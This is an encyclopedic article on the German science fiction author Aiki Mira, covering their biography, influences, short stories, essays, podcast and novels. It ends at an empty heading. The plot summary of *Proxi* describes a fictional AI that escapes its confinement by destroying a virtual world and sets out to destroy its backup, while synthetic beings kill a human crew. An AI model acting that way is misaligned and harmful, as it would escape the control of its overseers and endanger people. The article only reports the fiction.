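# Aiki Mira: the career of a German science fiction author

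## Who is Aiki Mira, and how did they come to write science fiction?

Aiki Mira is the pen name of a German science fiction author who lives in Hamburg. Mira's first published story appeared in the computer magazine *c't* in 2021. Mira has since published five novels, essays and many short stories, and has won the main German science fiction prizes. Much of the fiction takes place on an Earth whose climate has collapsed, among people who live with implants, altered genes, virtual worlds and artificial minds. It is largely cyberpunk, which is about people living with invasive digital technology, and biopunk, which is about people living with altered biology. Mira is non-binary and uses either no pronouns or, in English, they/them.

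### The public biography

Mira has made little public about the years before the first story, and publishers repeat the same few facts almost word for word. The fullest version is in S. Fischer's *Proxi*, a sheet the Frankfurt publisher uses to offer Mira's fourth novel to foreign publishers. It says that Mira studied media communication in London and Bremen, did research on gaming, and now lives "in Hamburg and in the world of science fiction". A short online biography, *Aiki Mira*, lists the same studies and repeats the joke. Mira also researched youth culture. Neither text gives years, a university or the title of a study, so it is unclear how long Mira spent in academia or whether that time overlapped with the first stories.

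Mira's research subject turns up again in the fiction. Kawi, one of the three main characters of *Proxi*, used to be the best player in the world at her game. At forty she is in debt, has just deleted the log-ins to ten gaming accounts, and is trying to get into an addiction programme that requires her to block them all. She remembers that men found her aloofness mysterious and that other women who played found her cold. This reads like the work of someone who has studied players, though that is an inference from the novel's opening chapters. The biographies mention the research but don't connect it to the fiction.

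The publishers also agree on the themes of Mira's work. S. Fischer presents Mira as a non-binary author exploring the boundaries of human relationships and identity, and *Aiki Mira*, a note from the French publisher Asiathèque, uses nearly the same phrase.

*Utopischer Impuls als Widerstand* ("utopian impulse as resistance"), a long portrait by janas gebauer (2026) for the almanac of the German magazine *Oya*, draws on conversations with Mira and gives more detail about Mira's working life. Mira is a frequent guest at Otherland, a science fiction bookshop in Berlin, and runs writing workshops in Hamburg schools. Mira has noticed that many young people fear the future, above all because of the climate, but that they differ widely in whether they can picture themselves shaping it. That confidence seems to Mira to be a privilege of education, and Mira hopes that writing about a good future will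 give some of it to children who lack it.

### The way into science fiction

Mira's account of how they came to the genre is more about reading and language than events. Neither the portrait nor Mira's July 2026 keynote at EuroCon, the European science fiction convention, includes when they began writing or what prompted them to. The only firm date is that of their first publication, and they may have started writing well before it. Mira told gebauer about failed texts that were never published but were perhaps necessary, because they made room for the next one.

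The keynote *My Croatian Grandmother spoke to me in French* (Mira, 2026) names one early encounter, with *A Clockwork Orange*, the 1962 novel by the English writer Anthony Burgess. Its narrator, a violent teenager named Alex, speaks Nadsat, a slang that Burgess put together from Russian, Cockney and his own inventions. The word "droogs" appears in the second sentence, and readers have to work out from the context that it means Alex's friends. For Mira the effect is physical, because a few lines are enough to put the reader in a different world and a different body. The slang is also political, because anyone who speaks it refuses the language of the authorities.

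Mira describes the book as one of their first encounters with "language and what it can do", which explains a good deal about the kind of writer they became. Readers and critics usually discuss science fiction in terms of its ideas or worldbuilding. Mira thinks the genre's deepest effects come from its language, and finds it odd that so few people talk about it that way.

In the conversation with gebauer, Mira comes closest to explaining why they write science fiction rather than another kind of writing that plays with language. Mira considers queer writing to be a sort of science fiction already. The argument comes from José Esteban Muñoz, a Cuban American theorist who held that queerness is not yet here and that queer people therefore have to think beyond the present towards other ways of living. On this view, anyone who writes about queer lives is already speculating, and science fiction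 is the genre with the tools for it. Mira also expects science fiction readers to be readier than most to meet unfamiliar bodies and relationships, because the other and the strange are among the genre's oldest subjects.

A story set in the future gives readers a space between the present and what is to come. There they can see which struggles people have won and which are still ahead, and rest for a while in a world that accepts them. Mira thinks such a space, even if only imagined, can be a matter of survival for some readers. This is also why Mira wants the characters to come to a good end and feels responsible for them, much as for other people.

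### Partners in a dialogue

Mira sees science fiction as a conversation between generations. Mira told gebauer that their own partners in it are writers of the feminist science fiction that began in the 1960s and 1970s: Ursula K. Le Guin, James Tiptree Jr., Joanna Russ, Margaret Atwood, Samuel R. Delany and Octavia E. Butler. Mira asked what these writers' books still offer today and how new texts could develop the conversation. The earlier writers had made room in the genre for women, and Mira wanted to make more room for queer lives. Mira calls the resulting work Queer\*SF, science fiction that imagines other bodies, genders and ways of living in its form as well as its content.

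Le Guin matters most, and *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Mira's favourite among her novels, comes up several times in the keynote. In the book, Genly Ai, an envoy from another world, arrives on the planet Gethen and encounters the word "shifgrethor", which stands for a mixture of honour and social presence. He never fully translates it, because he does not come from the world in which it has its meaning. He and Estraven, who comes from Gethen, still grow close. Mira calls this "impossible empathy", the capacity to stay in a relationship with someone without fully understanding them.

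Le Guin also contributed a theory of plot. In her 1986 essay on the "carrier bag" theory of fiction, she asked writers to stop telling stories of a hero who conquers and kills, and to think of a narrative as a bag that can hold many things. gebauer finds this approach throughout Mira's fiction. The novels are told in several voices, and plants, fungi, microbes, landscapes and embodied artificial intelligences count as characters with their own stories. Drawing also on the biologist and theorist Donna Haraway, who writes about humans and other species as companions, Mira concludes that fiction has to give up its purely human point of view.

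Mira learned from James Tiptree Jr. that "masculine style" is a construction. Tiptree was the pen name of Alice Sheldon, and some of the styles she wrote in passed for masculine until her identity came out. Russ's *How to Suppress Women's Writing* (1983) explains why such writers had so little standing. It documents the excuses critics used to keep whole bodies of work out of serious consideration, and Mira thinks critics dismiss genre fiction in the same way. Delany wrote queer Black futures long before there was a vocabulary for them, and Butler wrote Black women into the far future. Mira believes that the people who pushed the form furthest were often women, queer people and Black people because they had the most at stake.

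Mira compiled this list in interviews and speeches after publishing several novels, partly to place those novels in a tradition, so it is not a reliable record of early reading. None of the novelists in the keynote wrote in German, although Mira cites some of them in German editions. The living writers whom Mira discusses at length come from elsewhere in Europe. In *Amatka*, by the Swedish author Karin Tidbeck, objects dissolve into a shapeless substance unless people keep naming them. Sabrina Calvo, who writes in French, breaks up her sentences until, in Mira's reading, their form becomes a queer body. Both writers treat language as something that makes a world, as Mira had found Burgess doing.

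### A family of many languages

One source of Mira's interest in invented words is their family. Mira's grandmother, who is mentioned in the keynote's title, was a translator. She was Croatian, in the terms of a country that no longer exists, and she married into a Serbian life. Mira never learned Croatian or Serbian, so the two spoke only French together, a language foreign to both their countries. The family still has many languages and accents, and Mira does not know all of them.

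Mira only later worked out what this had to do with their fiction. While writing essays, they told gebauer, they became more aware of having a "postmigrant" perspective, a word for the outlook of people whose families have migrated and of societies that migration has shaped. Other people do not usually see Mira that way. Then Mira came across the Italian-Australian philosopher Rosi Braidotti's remark that she always writes "with an accent". It stayed with Mira for a long time and made clear to them that they kept inventing languages and words for their stories because of the background they came from. This is Mira's own interpretation, but it is specific, and they are well placed to give it.

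The best-known result is Euromish, the mixed language of *Proxi*. To create it, Mira studied the slang of young people in several European countries and found Turkish, Arabic and Croatian words in use on both sides of many borders. The novel also deals with the difficulty of living between languages. Tell, a courier, fled to the city of Europolis with his sister ten years before the story starts. They taught themselves the local speech with great effort, but drifted apart as they learned it and still do not feel at home. Kawi, the former player, earns her living by looking for the remaining mistakes in machine translations.

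Mira connects all this with queer experience. Mira thinks that migrants and queer people both have to translate themselves, fail at it and look for better words, and that both need to find a place together before anything else can happen. In Mira's view, languages and accents contain homes that people can carry to a new place. The novels are full of groups who set up such a home in unpromising surroundings, often around a meal. Mira sees even a laid table as a utopian gesture, because it invites people to sit down.

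Mira's grandmother believed that a text gains something in translation, contrary to the usual complaint that something gets lost. Mira has built on this idea, seeing the gap between two languages as full of possible meanings and a person from a family like theirs as carrying several such gaps at once. This generous view of misunderstanding fits a writer who expects readers to pick up unfamiliar slang from the dialogue.

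### The German setting

German-language science fiction is a small field, and even people who work with the genre can overlook it. gebauer, for example, had used science fiction, especially Le Guin's, in workshops about the future for some time, but she was aware of hardly any German-language authors until mid-2024, when she read an interview with Mira in the Berlin newspaper *taz*. The headline was a quotation, "the most important genre of our time".

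New writers in this field usually start with short stories in magazines. Some of these magazines, such as *Exodus*, specialize in science fiction. Mira began in *c't*, a computer magazine that also prints science fiction stories. First novels mostly come out with small presses, as Mira's first two novels did. Large publishers take on few newcomers. Mira reached one with *Proxi*, published in 2024 by Fischer Tor, the science fiction and fantasy imprint of S. Fischer.

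Small presses have little money for advertising, so readers discover new authors largely through prizes. The two most important are the Kurd Laßwitz Preis (KLP) and the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis (DSFP), both annual prizes for German-language science fiction. People who work in the genre decide the KLP, mainly by vote, and it carries no prize money. The DSFP belongs to the Science Fiction Club Deutschland, whose jury chooses the best novel and the best short story. Mira has won both prizes, as well as the Chrysalis Award, which the European Science Fiction Society gives to newcomers.

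People abroad now ask Mira about the German scene as a whole. In September 2025, Confluences, an international online festival curated by the French publisher Edition Hikaya, broadcast a conversation with Mira about German science fiction and fantasy. The host, also a science fiction author, wrote afterwards in *Confluences 2025* (2025) that she had enjoyed learning about Mira's work and the German field in general.

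## What has Aiki Mira written and edited besides novels?

### The first stories

Mira became known through three short stories published in 2021, a year before the first novel. The debut, "Das Universum ohne Eisbärin", appeared in issue 5/2021 of *c't*. It was the issue's only short fiction, and the download came out a day before the printed magazine, according to Author Wars' bibliographic record *c't, #5/2021* (2021). For File 770's *2022 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Finalists* (2022), a list of nominees on an American fan news site, Cora Buhlert translated the title as "The universe without a female polar bear", as the German ending *-in* makes the bear female.

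"Vorsicht synthetisches Leben" followed in issue 43 of *Exodus*, which René Moreau publishes himself and edits with Heinz Wipperfürth and Hans Jürgen Kugler. *Vorsicht* is the word on German warning signs, and Buhlert's translation of the title, "Careful, synthetic life!", keeps the tone of a warning. Mira returned to manufactured life in *Proxi*, where one of the main characters, Dion, is an artificial intelligence in a biosynthetic body.

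The third story, "Utopie27", established Mira's reputation and won both the DSFP and the KLP in 2022. Yvonne Tunnat and Franz Hardt summarised most of the plot in the DSFP jury's speech of praise, printed in the Science Fiction Club Deutschland's *Andromeda Nachrichten 278*. The narrator, Lu, has recently lost her brother Kajin, a successful gamer. The two had lost their parents early and were very close. Since his death Lu has not left her flat, where old food is rotting. Every day she meets a digital copy of Kajin in Utopie26, a virtual afterlife, and she remarks that he spends more time with her now than he ever did alive. She had always thought that the dead disappear, but she finds that they grow deeper into the living.

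Lu designs virtual memorial pages and organises virtual funerals in a world where young people no longer live to grow old. She compares them to seedlings that snap in the first storm or dry up in the first drought. Then Kajin's copy tells her that he and all the other digital inhabitants of Utopie26 have joined together and are moving on. She can no longer reach them, so she loses her brother a second time. Neighbours bring her food and repair her bathroom, but it doesn't save her. In the last line she closes her eyes and flies, and the sentence breaks off at a dash.

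The meaning of that dash depends on the title, Utopie27, which is the name of the next version of the afterlife, where the digitised dead do not know that they are in a simulation. The jurors Tunnat and Hardt see several ways to read the ending. Lu may already be dead without knowing it. She may believe that she is inside Utopie27 and simply be escaping from it. Or she may be alive in the real world and about to die by accident, as perhaps Kajin did. They do not choose between these readings, since Lu herself can no longer tell what is real.

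Tunnat and Hardt were giving a speech of praise, so they had little reason to discuss the story's faults, but they support their admiration with examples. They quote a sentence in which the sound of a tuba comes through the walls like a scent, and they single out the details Mira gives to minor characters. Several elements of the story return in the novels. *Proxi* also has a gamer, a virtual world that people can lose overnight and neighbours who look after one another. The main difference is the ending. Mira told gebauer how much it matters to them that their characters come to a good end, but Lu does not get one, or at least readers can't be sure that she does. Mira may have formed that view only after writing this story, or may count the flight as an escape.

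### An anthology made from pictures

"Utopie27" first appeared in *Am Anfang war das Bild* ("in the beginning was the image"), an anthology that Mira edited with Uli Bendick and Mario Franke. Hirnkost, a small press in Berlin, published the anthology in 2021. Author Wars' *Am Anfang war das Bild* (2021) describes a hardback of 304 pages and quotes a note in the book that dates the first printing to February 2023. That date can't be right for the original edition, because the 2022 DSFP was open only to texts first printed in 2021, and the jury took "Utopie27" from this book.

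The three editors wanted to see how pictures and stories would influence each other. According to BookBeat's *Am Anfang war das Bild*, artists first made images specially for the project. The editors then asked authors to write stories inspired by these images, and the stories in turn inspired new pictures. The book contains 18 stories, each placed between two pictures, so that readers can follow an idea from image to text and back to image. The authors include Heidrun Jänchen, Achim Stößer, Christian Endres and Isabell Hemmrich. Mira also wrote one of the 18 stories, presumably in response to a picture as well.

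BookBeat credits all three editors with the plan, so it is unclear who dealt with the artists, who chose the texts and who worked on them with the authors. This makes it hard to judge how much Mira contributed to the book's quality. The selection did well by outside standards, since the DSFP jury also shortlisted two stories by other contributors: Janika Rehak's "Onkel Nate" ("Uncle Nate", a shortened title) and Marco Rauch's "Der Erleger" ("The Slayer").

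gebauer writes that Mira co-edits anthologies, in the plural, but *Am Anfang war das Bild* is the only one with a clear record of Mira as an editor. Nor is there good evidence that Mira has edited a magazine. The Goodreads page *Aiki Mira* does include a 2022 issue of *Queer\*Welten*, a German magazine of queer science fiction and fantasy, among Mira's works. Goodreads also credits contributors to collective volumes, though, so the entry most likely means that Mira wrote something for the issue.

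### Later stories and translations

Mira kept writing short fiction after turning to novels. Besides *c't* and *Exodus*, Mira has written for the magazines *Phantastisch!*, *Queer\*Welten* and *Future Fiction Magazine*. Goodreads lists 23 works under Mira's name, but that figure combines novels, anthologies and magazine issues, so it is not a count of the stories.

In March 2024 Mira contributed to *Strandgut* ("flotsam"), another Hirnkost anthology, this time edited by Marianne Labisch. Its twenty authors write about refugees in settings well beyond the present. Schweitzer Online's *Strandgut* (2024) mentions distant planets, alternative worlds, life under water and refugees among dragons and unicorns. The theme suited Mira, who expects flight and migration to become a basic experience for most people as the climate collapses. The list of contributors also shows how small the German field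 is. Jänchen, Stößer and Rehak had all written for *Am Anfang war das Bild*, and Tunnat had sat on the jury that honoured "Utopie27".

Michael Wehren edited *Andymonaden*, an anthology of twelve new stories that respond to Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller's 1982 novel *Andymon*. The Berlin publisher Memoranda released it on 6 October 2025. Schweitzer Online's *Andymonaden* (2025) calls *Andymon* the most popular science fiction novel of the GDR, a positive utopia about humanity's new beginning in space and a society made up of siblings. The contributors were free to read the novel against the grain and retell its world. Mira's story is apparently called "Ausreißende Sterne" ("runaway stars"). It is the clearest case of Mira responding to a German-language predecessor, as the older writers Mira usually names as partners in a dialogue wrote in English. The exchange also crosses the former border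 between East and West Germany.

Readers abroad know Mira mainly through the short stories. S. Fischer reports translations into English, French and Chinese. The first text to appear in French has a title meaning "A fluctuation in the void", according to *Aiki Mira*, the author note from Asiathèque. The note is undated but mentions prizes from 2023, so the translation cannot be much older than that.

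Mira has a story in English in *Amplitudes* (2025), an anthology of queer and trans futures. The book has 604 ratings on Goodreads, about ten times as many as any of Mira's novels. The ratings are for the whole volume, which has many authors, and the site's users read mostly in English, so the count is weak evidence of what readers thought of Mira's story. It suggests, though, that one story in English can put Mira's name in front of more people than a prize-winning novel in German.

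### The essays

Mira began writing about the genre almost as soon as they began publishing in it. In July 2021 *Queer\*Welten* announced an essay by Mira for its sixth issue, "Wovon träumen Androiden? Von Queer\*Scifi!" ("What do androids dream of? Of queer\* sci-fi!"), whose title plays on Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* A better-known piece, "Was ist Queer\*SF? Mehr als nur Science Fiction!" ("What is Queer\*SF? More than just science fiction!"), appeared on 17 August 2022 in Tor Online, the web magazine of Fischer Tor. Mira had just published a first novel with a small press, and *Proxi* followed two years later.

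The essay serves as a manifesto. In gebauer's summary, Queer\*SF puts queer lives into gripping stories with complex characters. Some of these lives have become ordinary in the imagined future, while others still involve struggle. Readers get used to the first kind and see what people endure in the second, and the conventions of the genre loosen along with those of society. For Mira, the stories must both resist the present and show a desire for other bodies, relationships and societies, along with the belief that people can win this fight.

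Mira wants the form to change too, down to the grammar. In the novel *Titans Kinder*, three delegates each introduce themselves as one "of Jona" because they are several persons who share a single identity, and another character asks whether the law on Earth now recognises this. The 2026 keynote includes an older example, "Love Is the Plan the Plan Is Death" by James Tiptree Jr., in which two lovers called Moggadeet and Leelyloo blend their names until they become one new being. Mira values such passages because the sentence carries out the change it describes. A story with many queer characters would still not meet this demand if it told their lives in the usual way.

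Mira's second major essay, "Post-Cli-Fi. Weil Kollaps die Konstante ist oder: in der Ohnmacht weiterschreiben" ("Because collapse is the constant, or: to go on writing in powerlessness"), appeared in the online magazine *Demokratischer Salon* in February 2024. "Cli-fi" is short for climate fiction, which often warns of a catastrophe to come. Mira's Post-Cli-Fi starts later, when climate collapse has become normal. Its characters are thrown into failing ecosystems and institutions, and the plot develops from what they can still do there.

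In gebauer's account, these stories are neither dystopias, in which people are helpless, nor utopias, in which they can do anything. Somebody wishes for something that is missing and begins to change things. Mira calls this the "utopian impulse", a phrase from the planning scholar Leonie Sandercock. Many such small beginnings can add up to an opening that points beyond the end of the story. Utopia is then a process, and the characters don't have to reach a finished ideal society.

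One objection is that such fiction teaches readers to put up with a ruined planet. Mira sees the danger and told gebauer that it can be terrible to accept a "new normal" and just live on in it. But Mira can also see strength in people who make something new from what is left of a broken planet. While writing *Proxi*, Mira had imagined the devastated landscape as dead and was surprised when people settled in it. Groups that Mira had designed for chaos and destruction ended up cooperating because they had to share the same space. This answers the objection only in part, since cooperation between hostile groups in a novel is no evidence that real ones would cooperate. The essay's subtitle makes a more modest promise, to go on writing without pretending to have power over events.

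Mira's third large theme is the body, the subject of "Der schreibende Körper" ("the writing body"), published in the weekly *Die Zeit* in February 2024, and of an essay for the public broadcaster SWR in April 2025. gebauer cites the later essay as "Körper und Utopie" ("body and utopia"), apparently the same text as "Utopische Körper" ("utopian bodies"). In that essay, Mira argues for futures that include vulnerable, overlooked and despised bodies. Older utopias often populated their ideal worlds with ideal people. Mira sees utopia in how people receive one another, above all in whether they can cope with another person's body and the fact that it will change.

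Such changes include ageing, which Mira thinks people now treat mainly as an illness, and deliberate alterations such as implants and edited genes. Attitudes can change along with bodies when people spend time together, but Mira also wants to leave room for characters who never give up their aversion. Mira may find such people unbearable in real life but can try to get close to them in fiction, where a writer has control and can stop.

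In the keynote, Mira developed the argument further and contrasted it with the plans of technology billionaires, who in Mira's view see the body as something to leave behind on the way to superintelligence and eternal life. Mira's real-life counterexample is John McFall, a British Paralympic sprinter with an amputated leg, whom the European Space Agency selected in 2022 to find out what would have to change for people like him to fly in space. By 2025 the agency had found no technical or medical reason to keep him from long missions. The agency had previously selected people whose bodies suited spaceflight, and Mira calls its work on adapting spaceflight to a body "science fiction made real".

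### The podcast

From 2023 to 2025 Mira and the political scientist Isabella Hermann hosted a podcast for SWR Kultur, SWR's culture service, about science fiction radio plays, called *Das war morgen* ("that was tomorrow"). It introduced Mira to listeners who might never have read a magazine like *Exodus*.

Through the partnership, Mira also found a term that they feel describes their work well, "anti-dystopian" fiction. Hermann made the case for it in her book *Zukunft ohne Angst* ("future without fear", 2025), by which she meant stories about people who set off social and ecological change in the middle of a crisis. The term overlaps heavily with Post-Cli-Fi but also fits stories in which the crisis has nothing to do with the climate. Hermann had worked with Mira for about two years by then, so the match between her theory and Mira's fiction is less surprising.

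### The EuroCon keynote

Mira gave the keynote at EuroCon in Berlin on 3 July 2026, in English, and Tor Online published the text on 13 August. In the speech, Mira brings together the concerns of the essays and applies them to a new subject, the prose that large language models produce.

Mira regards language as a commons that its speakers make together and nobody owns. In Mira's view, the companies behind large language models have taken this commons, mostly as other people's writing, and now sell it back as progress. The models' output is correct and fluent but "undead", full of repetition and cliché. Mira compares it to what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called thoughtlessness, which she heard in the stock phrases of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, and understood as a failure of care and attention rather than of intelligence. Mira sees the models' language as part of "technofascism",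 the concentration of data, artificial intelligence and political power in a few unaccountable hands, and concludes that attention to style has become a form of resistance. Mira does not reject the technology altogether, and imagines many small language models that communities share and look after and that artists train themselves. Mira contrasts the single averaged voice of the large models mainly with translation, which moves towards what the translator does not yet understand and preserves differences. The European Union already works this way, with 24 official languages and 24 equally valid versions of every law, and Mira calls the European project a kind of science fiction. Mira thinks a European science fiction would also be based on translation, with room for contradictory histories and for bodies that earlier futures left out. Mira says that it does not exist yet and that they do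 not know what it will sound like.

Mira cites a 2025 study which found that groups using a language model came up with very similar ideas, and another which found that people felt less creative when they used one. These findings give some support to Mira's worry about imagination, but they do not show that machine-written prose must be thoughtless in Arendt's sense. That is a philosophical judgement based on the comparison with Eichmann's clichés, and the case for translation does not depend on it. Mira also practises translation. The speech includes a passage in French from Sabrina Calvo's novel *Toxoplasma*, and Mira added an English version to the published text.

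## Which novels has Aiki Mira published, and with whom?

Mira published five novels in a little over three years. The first three came from three different small presses and the last two from Fischer Tor.

| Novel | Publisher | Published | Pages | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titans Kinder* ("Titan's children") | p.machinery | June 2022 | 192 | Space, apparently Saturn's moon Titan |
| *Neongrau* ("neon grey") | Polarise | December 2022 | 520 | Hamburg in 2112 |
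| *Neurobiest* ("neurobeast") | Eridanus | 2023 | 400 | An Earth with a new climate |
| *Proxi* | Fischer Tor | 25 September 2024 | 336 | The city of Europolis, a plastic wasteland and a virtual world |
| *Denial of Service* | Fischer Tor | 29 October 2025 | 256 | Frankfurt am Main |

### Three novels with small presses

The first novel is subtitled *Eine Space-Utopie* ("a space utopia"). In its scene with the three delegates who share the identity of Jona, the first delegate is "eine von Jona", with the feminine word for "one", and introduces the next as "einer von Jona", with the masculine, a distinction that English can't easily copy. A single identity therefore contains more than one gender as well as more than one body. Of the two characters who meet the delegates, Rain already knows the word for such a being, "Polyperson", while Verve stares open-mouthed. Mira told gebauer that they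 use their stories to try out how relationships develop, even those that begin with prejudice or unequal power, and one of their questions is whether several identities can live well together.

*Neongrau* (2023) is set in Mira's home city, Hamburg, in 2112. According to the publisher's description accompanying the audiobook, heavy rain keeps flooding the city, a slum of floating containers has formed in the inland delta, and a gigantic stadium towers over everything. Fans from all over the world travel to the stadium for the Tournament of Legends, where famous "glam gamers" play in virtual reality. Go Kazumi loves the games too, but prefers doing stunts on an old-fashioned skateboard. After a fall that seems to end Go's career, Go gets a job in the stadium with the Rahmani siblings, the most famous gamers in Germany. The plot also involves a bomb attack, illegal arenas, technology activists,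 cyberdrugs, artificial intelligences and a girl. The description never uses a pronoun for Go, and it puts Go's nickname, Stuntboi, in square brackets in the middle of the name, like a player's handle.

gebauer quotes a short passage that is quieter than this plot suggests. Wozniak, who hates robots, suspects that Tayo has brought him to a robot joint. Tayo explains that it is more of a walk-in vending machine and shows him where to order and pay. Wozniak growls something racist and obscene, which Tayo doesn't hear because he is ordering tea for them both. Wozniak is just as hostile at the end of the scene. Mira wants to leave room for characters like him, who hold on to their aversion.

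Some catalogues date *Neongrau* to 2023 because that is the year printed in the book. Author Wars' record of the novel quotes the note "1. Auflage 2023" ("first edition 2023"), and the copyright year is the same. Publishers often date a book that comes out in December to the following year, and Polarise presumably did so here.

In Mira's biopunk novel *Neurobiest*, the biohackers Crispin and Aruke build cells that cooperate and join with other organisms to pool their abilities. They want to equip the remaining life on Earth to survive the new climate. Their friend Soho explains this to a visitor, Riva, and contrasts it with the misreading of Darwin as survival of the strongest, which has become a metaphor for capital and competition. The speech is almost an essay, which is a risk for a novelist with so many theories, but Mira lightens it by letting Soho feel pleased at having repeated Aruke's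 views exactly. When Riva asks which pronoun Soho uses, Soho grins and says their generation is past all that, "beyond everything".

The narrator does use pronouns, however, calling Soho *sie* ("she") and Crispin "them", an English word that Mira puts into a German sentence. The word appears in a scene where the group carries plastic chairs and a table outside on a warm evening. Crispin sits wrapped in foil against the sun, and another friend, Kenoah, passes fresh vegetable rolls through the window. Such meals are rare in Mira's novels. As gebauer notes, the characters mostly gulp down brightly coloured synthetic food, some of it poisonous or addictive, alone and while doing something else. Food also marks class, since people look down on anyone who doesn't know how to eat the modern kind.

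### *Proxi*

The fourth novel is about the loss of a virtual world, also called Proxi, where people lead second lives. Its German subtitle is *Eine Endzeitutopie*, roughly "an end-times utopia". The translated opening chapters in Mira's *Proxi. An Apocalyptic Utopia* (2024) show why two of the main characters need this world so badly.

Tell, the courier, carries sensitive data on a chip in his body and supports his sister and niece with the pay. At night he becomes Monae, a woman and famous singer who detests Tell's hairy body. War and climate disasters have destroyed his home country. A virtual copy of it still exists, but he can't visit it because he is a new citizen of Europolis and his residency permit covers only one virtual world, Proxi. Kawi, the former champion gamer, has not left her tower block for ten years and flinches at the breeze from an open window. In Proxi she is a black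 panther and runs through a forest from before the climate crisis.

For Dion, the artificial intelligence in a synthetic body, Proxi is a prison. She works there as a security guard, in the avatar of a huge boxer with an electronic ankle tag. Before one of Monae's concerts, hunters hand her a cage holding Kawi, a panther illegally captured for the show. Monae orders Dion to let the panther go. Nobody has given Dion the code to the cage, but she knows it because she can see and alter the information that makes up Proxi. She opens the cage and wonders whether she also knows the code for her own tag. Then she takes all of Proxi apart, starting at the seams.

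This gives the book a better conflict than the usual treasure hunt. To get out, Dion destroys the only place where Monae can exist. Tell and Kawi don't know who was responsible. They set off in a solar-powered camper van to find a hidden backup of Proxi and soon pick up Dion, who has escaped from a secret laboratory belonging to Bot'Niza and intends to destroy the backup too. The opening chapters reveal what she has done, so the suspense comes from waiting for the others to find out.

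Their route crosses Proto, a sea that has evaporated and left its plastic behind. Waste, sand and sun have produced a new kind of ground, "plasse", and the skeletons of trees have colours that Mira names after industrial products and hazards, such as plutonium green and diesel yellow. The travellers meet a hermit who lives with her dogs in a wrecked plane. A community of dropouts that is trying to make the land fertile gives them three seeds. A theatre troupe helps Tell at least partly accept being Monae outside Proxi, and a colony of "solar trolls" persuades Kawi to play again. Bot'Niza's vehicles catch up with them during a storm, but the travellers get away.

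The backup is in a bunker under an old oil platform. Other synthetic people have killed the human crew there and begun to connect the virtual worlds in the archive. Dion, Tell and Kawi enter the copy of Proxi. Dion means to destroy it, and Kawi expects them all to die. Instead they reconnect the copy to the network and weaken the borders between it and the other worlds. Their experiences in Proto become part of the new structure. Much earlier in the book, Dion suggests something similar when she calls on the others to inject Proto into the system so that people like them can become visible, but readers have good reason not to trust her at that point.

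Mira calls the result the PolyWelt ("poly-world"), a network of all the worlds that is also the model for a real city where human and non-human people would live together as citizens. Mira described it to gebauer as a beautiful, wild idea that made sense in a story where digital life is the primary reality. The ending is darker than that description, because the work of connecting the worlds begins with the killing of the platform's crew, and nothing in the publisher's synopsis suggests that anyone is held responsible.

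Mira tells the story from several points of view, and the grammar reflects the characters' divided selves. In one sentence of the English sample, Monae "looks down at himself from above". The pronoun changes mid-sentence because the body on the bed is Tell's. Near the end, characters go "in:welt" ("in-world"), a coinage for entering the virtual worlds without an avatar. Even Proto has ambitions, and in one line she aims for the next star.

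### Euromish

The people of Europolis speak Euromish, or "Mush" for short. In the keynote, Mira quotes an exchange from the opening pages. Kawi shouts "Naspa!" and Tell, who doesn't know the word, asks "Wesh, sus?" Kawi explains that the sky has a poor resolution, meaning there isn't much light. He replies that this is "proto", and she calls him "Capitána Obvius".

Readers can follow this without a glossary because Tell needs the explanation too. The joke also shows that Kawi has spent so long in virtual worlds that she judges daylight like the picture on a screen. "Proto", the name of the wasteland, seems to have become an everyday adjective. The narrator adds that the language sounds slightly different from each speaker, so there is no correct version.

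One of the real words behind the idea is *yalla*, Arabic for "let's go". Mira traces it from Arabic into Turkish, German, the Scandinavian languages and the slang of the French suburbs, and points out that German teenagers who have never spoken Arabic at home use it. Burgess's Nadsat, which greatly impressed Mira, separates a gang of teenagers from everybody else. Euromish has the opposite function, since newcomers like Tell and his sister have to learn it to live in the city.

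Such a language is hard to translate. Charlie Wührer, who translated the sample chapters, leaves words such as "sus", "bre" and "magniv" as they are and relies on context to convey their meaning. That works well in dialogue, where most of these words are forms of address, exclamations or praise.

### *Denial of Service*

Mira's fifth novel, *Denial of Service* (2025), is a thriller that Fischer Tor published thirteen months after *Proxi*. In S. Fischer's description, Germany's first crypto-billionaire has privatised Frankfurt's military, police, transport and administration. An artificial neural network, a computer system that learns from data, supports all these institutions. It also connects residents to the city through chips in their brains, so they can operate buildings, machines and vehicles intuitively. The network always follows a code of ethics it developed itself.

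Then a homeless teenager dies. A group of coders and a bot look for the cause and uncover something monstrous, but the military intervenes before they can tell anyone. *Science for Fiction*, Berlin Science Week's announcement of a 2026 reading, mentions only one coder, a woman, so she is probably the main character. The novel's title refers to a type of cyberattack that overloads a computer until it can no longer respond, and it also fits a city that runs smoothly but lets a homeless teenager die.

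S. Fischer advertised *Proxi* as "visionary, queer and wildly entertaining", but *Denial of Service* as an exciting thriller about the future of our cities, with the keywords tech thriller, AI and cyberpunk. The newer book is also eighty pages shorter and is set in a city every German reader knows. These changes look like an attempt to reach people who don't usually read science fiction, though the publisher doesn't say so.

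The Berlin reading had a similar aim. Mira and Ingmar Mundt of the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies digital society, were to discuss with the audience how much of *Denial of Service* is already realistic and whether it is really about the present. The reading was part of a project that the agency con gressa runs with Berlin Science Week and the city's public libraries. The novel was then about a year old, and it still appears to be Mira's newest.

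### From small presses to Fischer Tor

Mira's first three novels each had a different publisher and different editors. Author Wars lists Kai Beisswenger and Michael Haitel as the editors of *Titans Kinder* (2022). Sandra Bollenbacher edited *Neongrau*, and Jana Hoffhenke edited *Neurobiest* (2023), according to the latter's record. The books' shared features, such as the experiments with pronouns and names, are therefore unlikely to come from an editor.

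Mira's reasons for changing press each time are unclear. The books differ greatly in length and type, and small presses can usually publish only a few titles a year, so an author who finishes three novels in quick succession may need more than one publisher. Mira talks publicly about what the novels are for and how they came about, but much less about the business side.

S. Fischer's interest is easier to explain, because Mira had won the KLP for both *Neongrau* and *Neurobiest* by the time *Proxi* appeared. Small presses had taken the risk of publishing Mira as an unknown author, and S. Fischer could then advertise the prizes, which it emphasises in its author notes.

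S. Fischer, the larger house, also has staff to sell a book abroad. The literary agency Gaeb & Eggers represents Mira, but S. Fischer's agency handles the film and foreign rights to *Proxi*. S. Fischer's English sample of the novel spells Kawi's name three ways and misspells the author's name as "Aki Mira" on the title page.

### Reception, radio and translation

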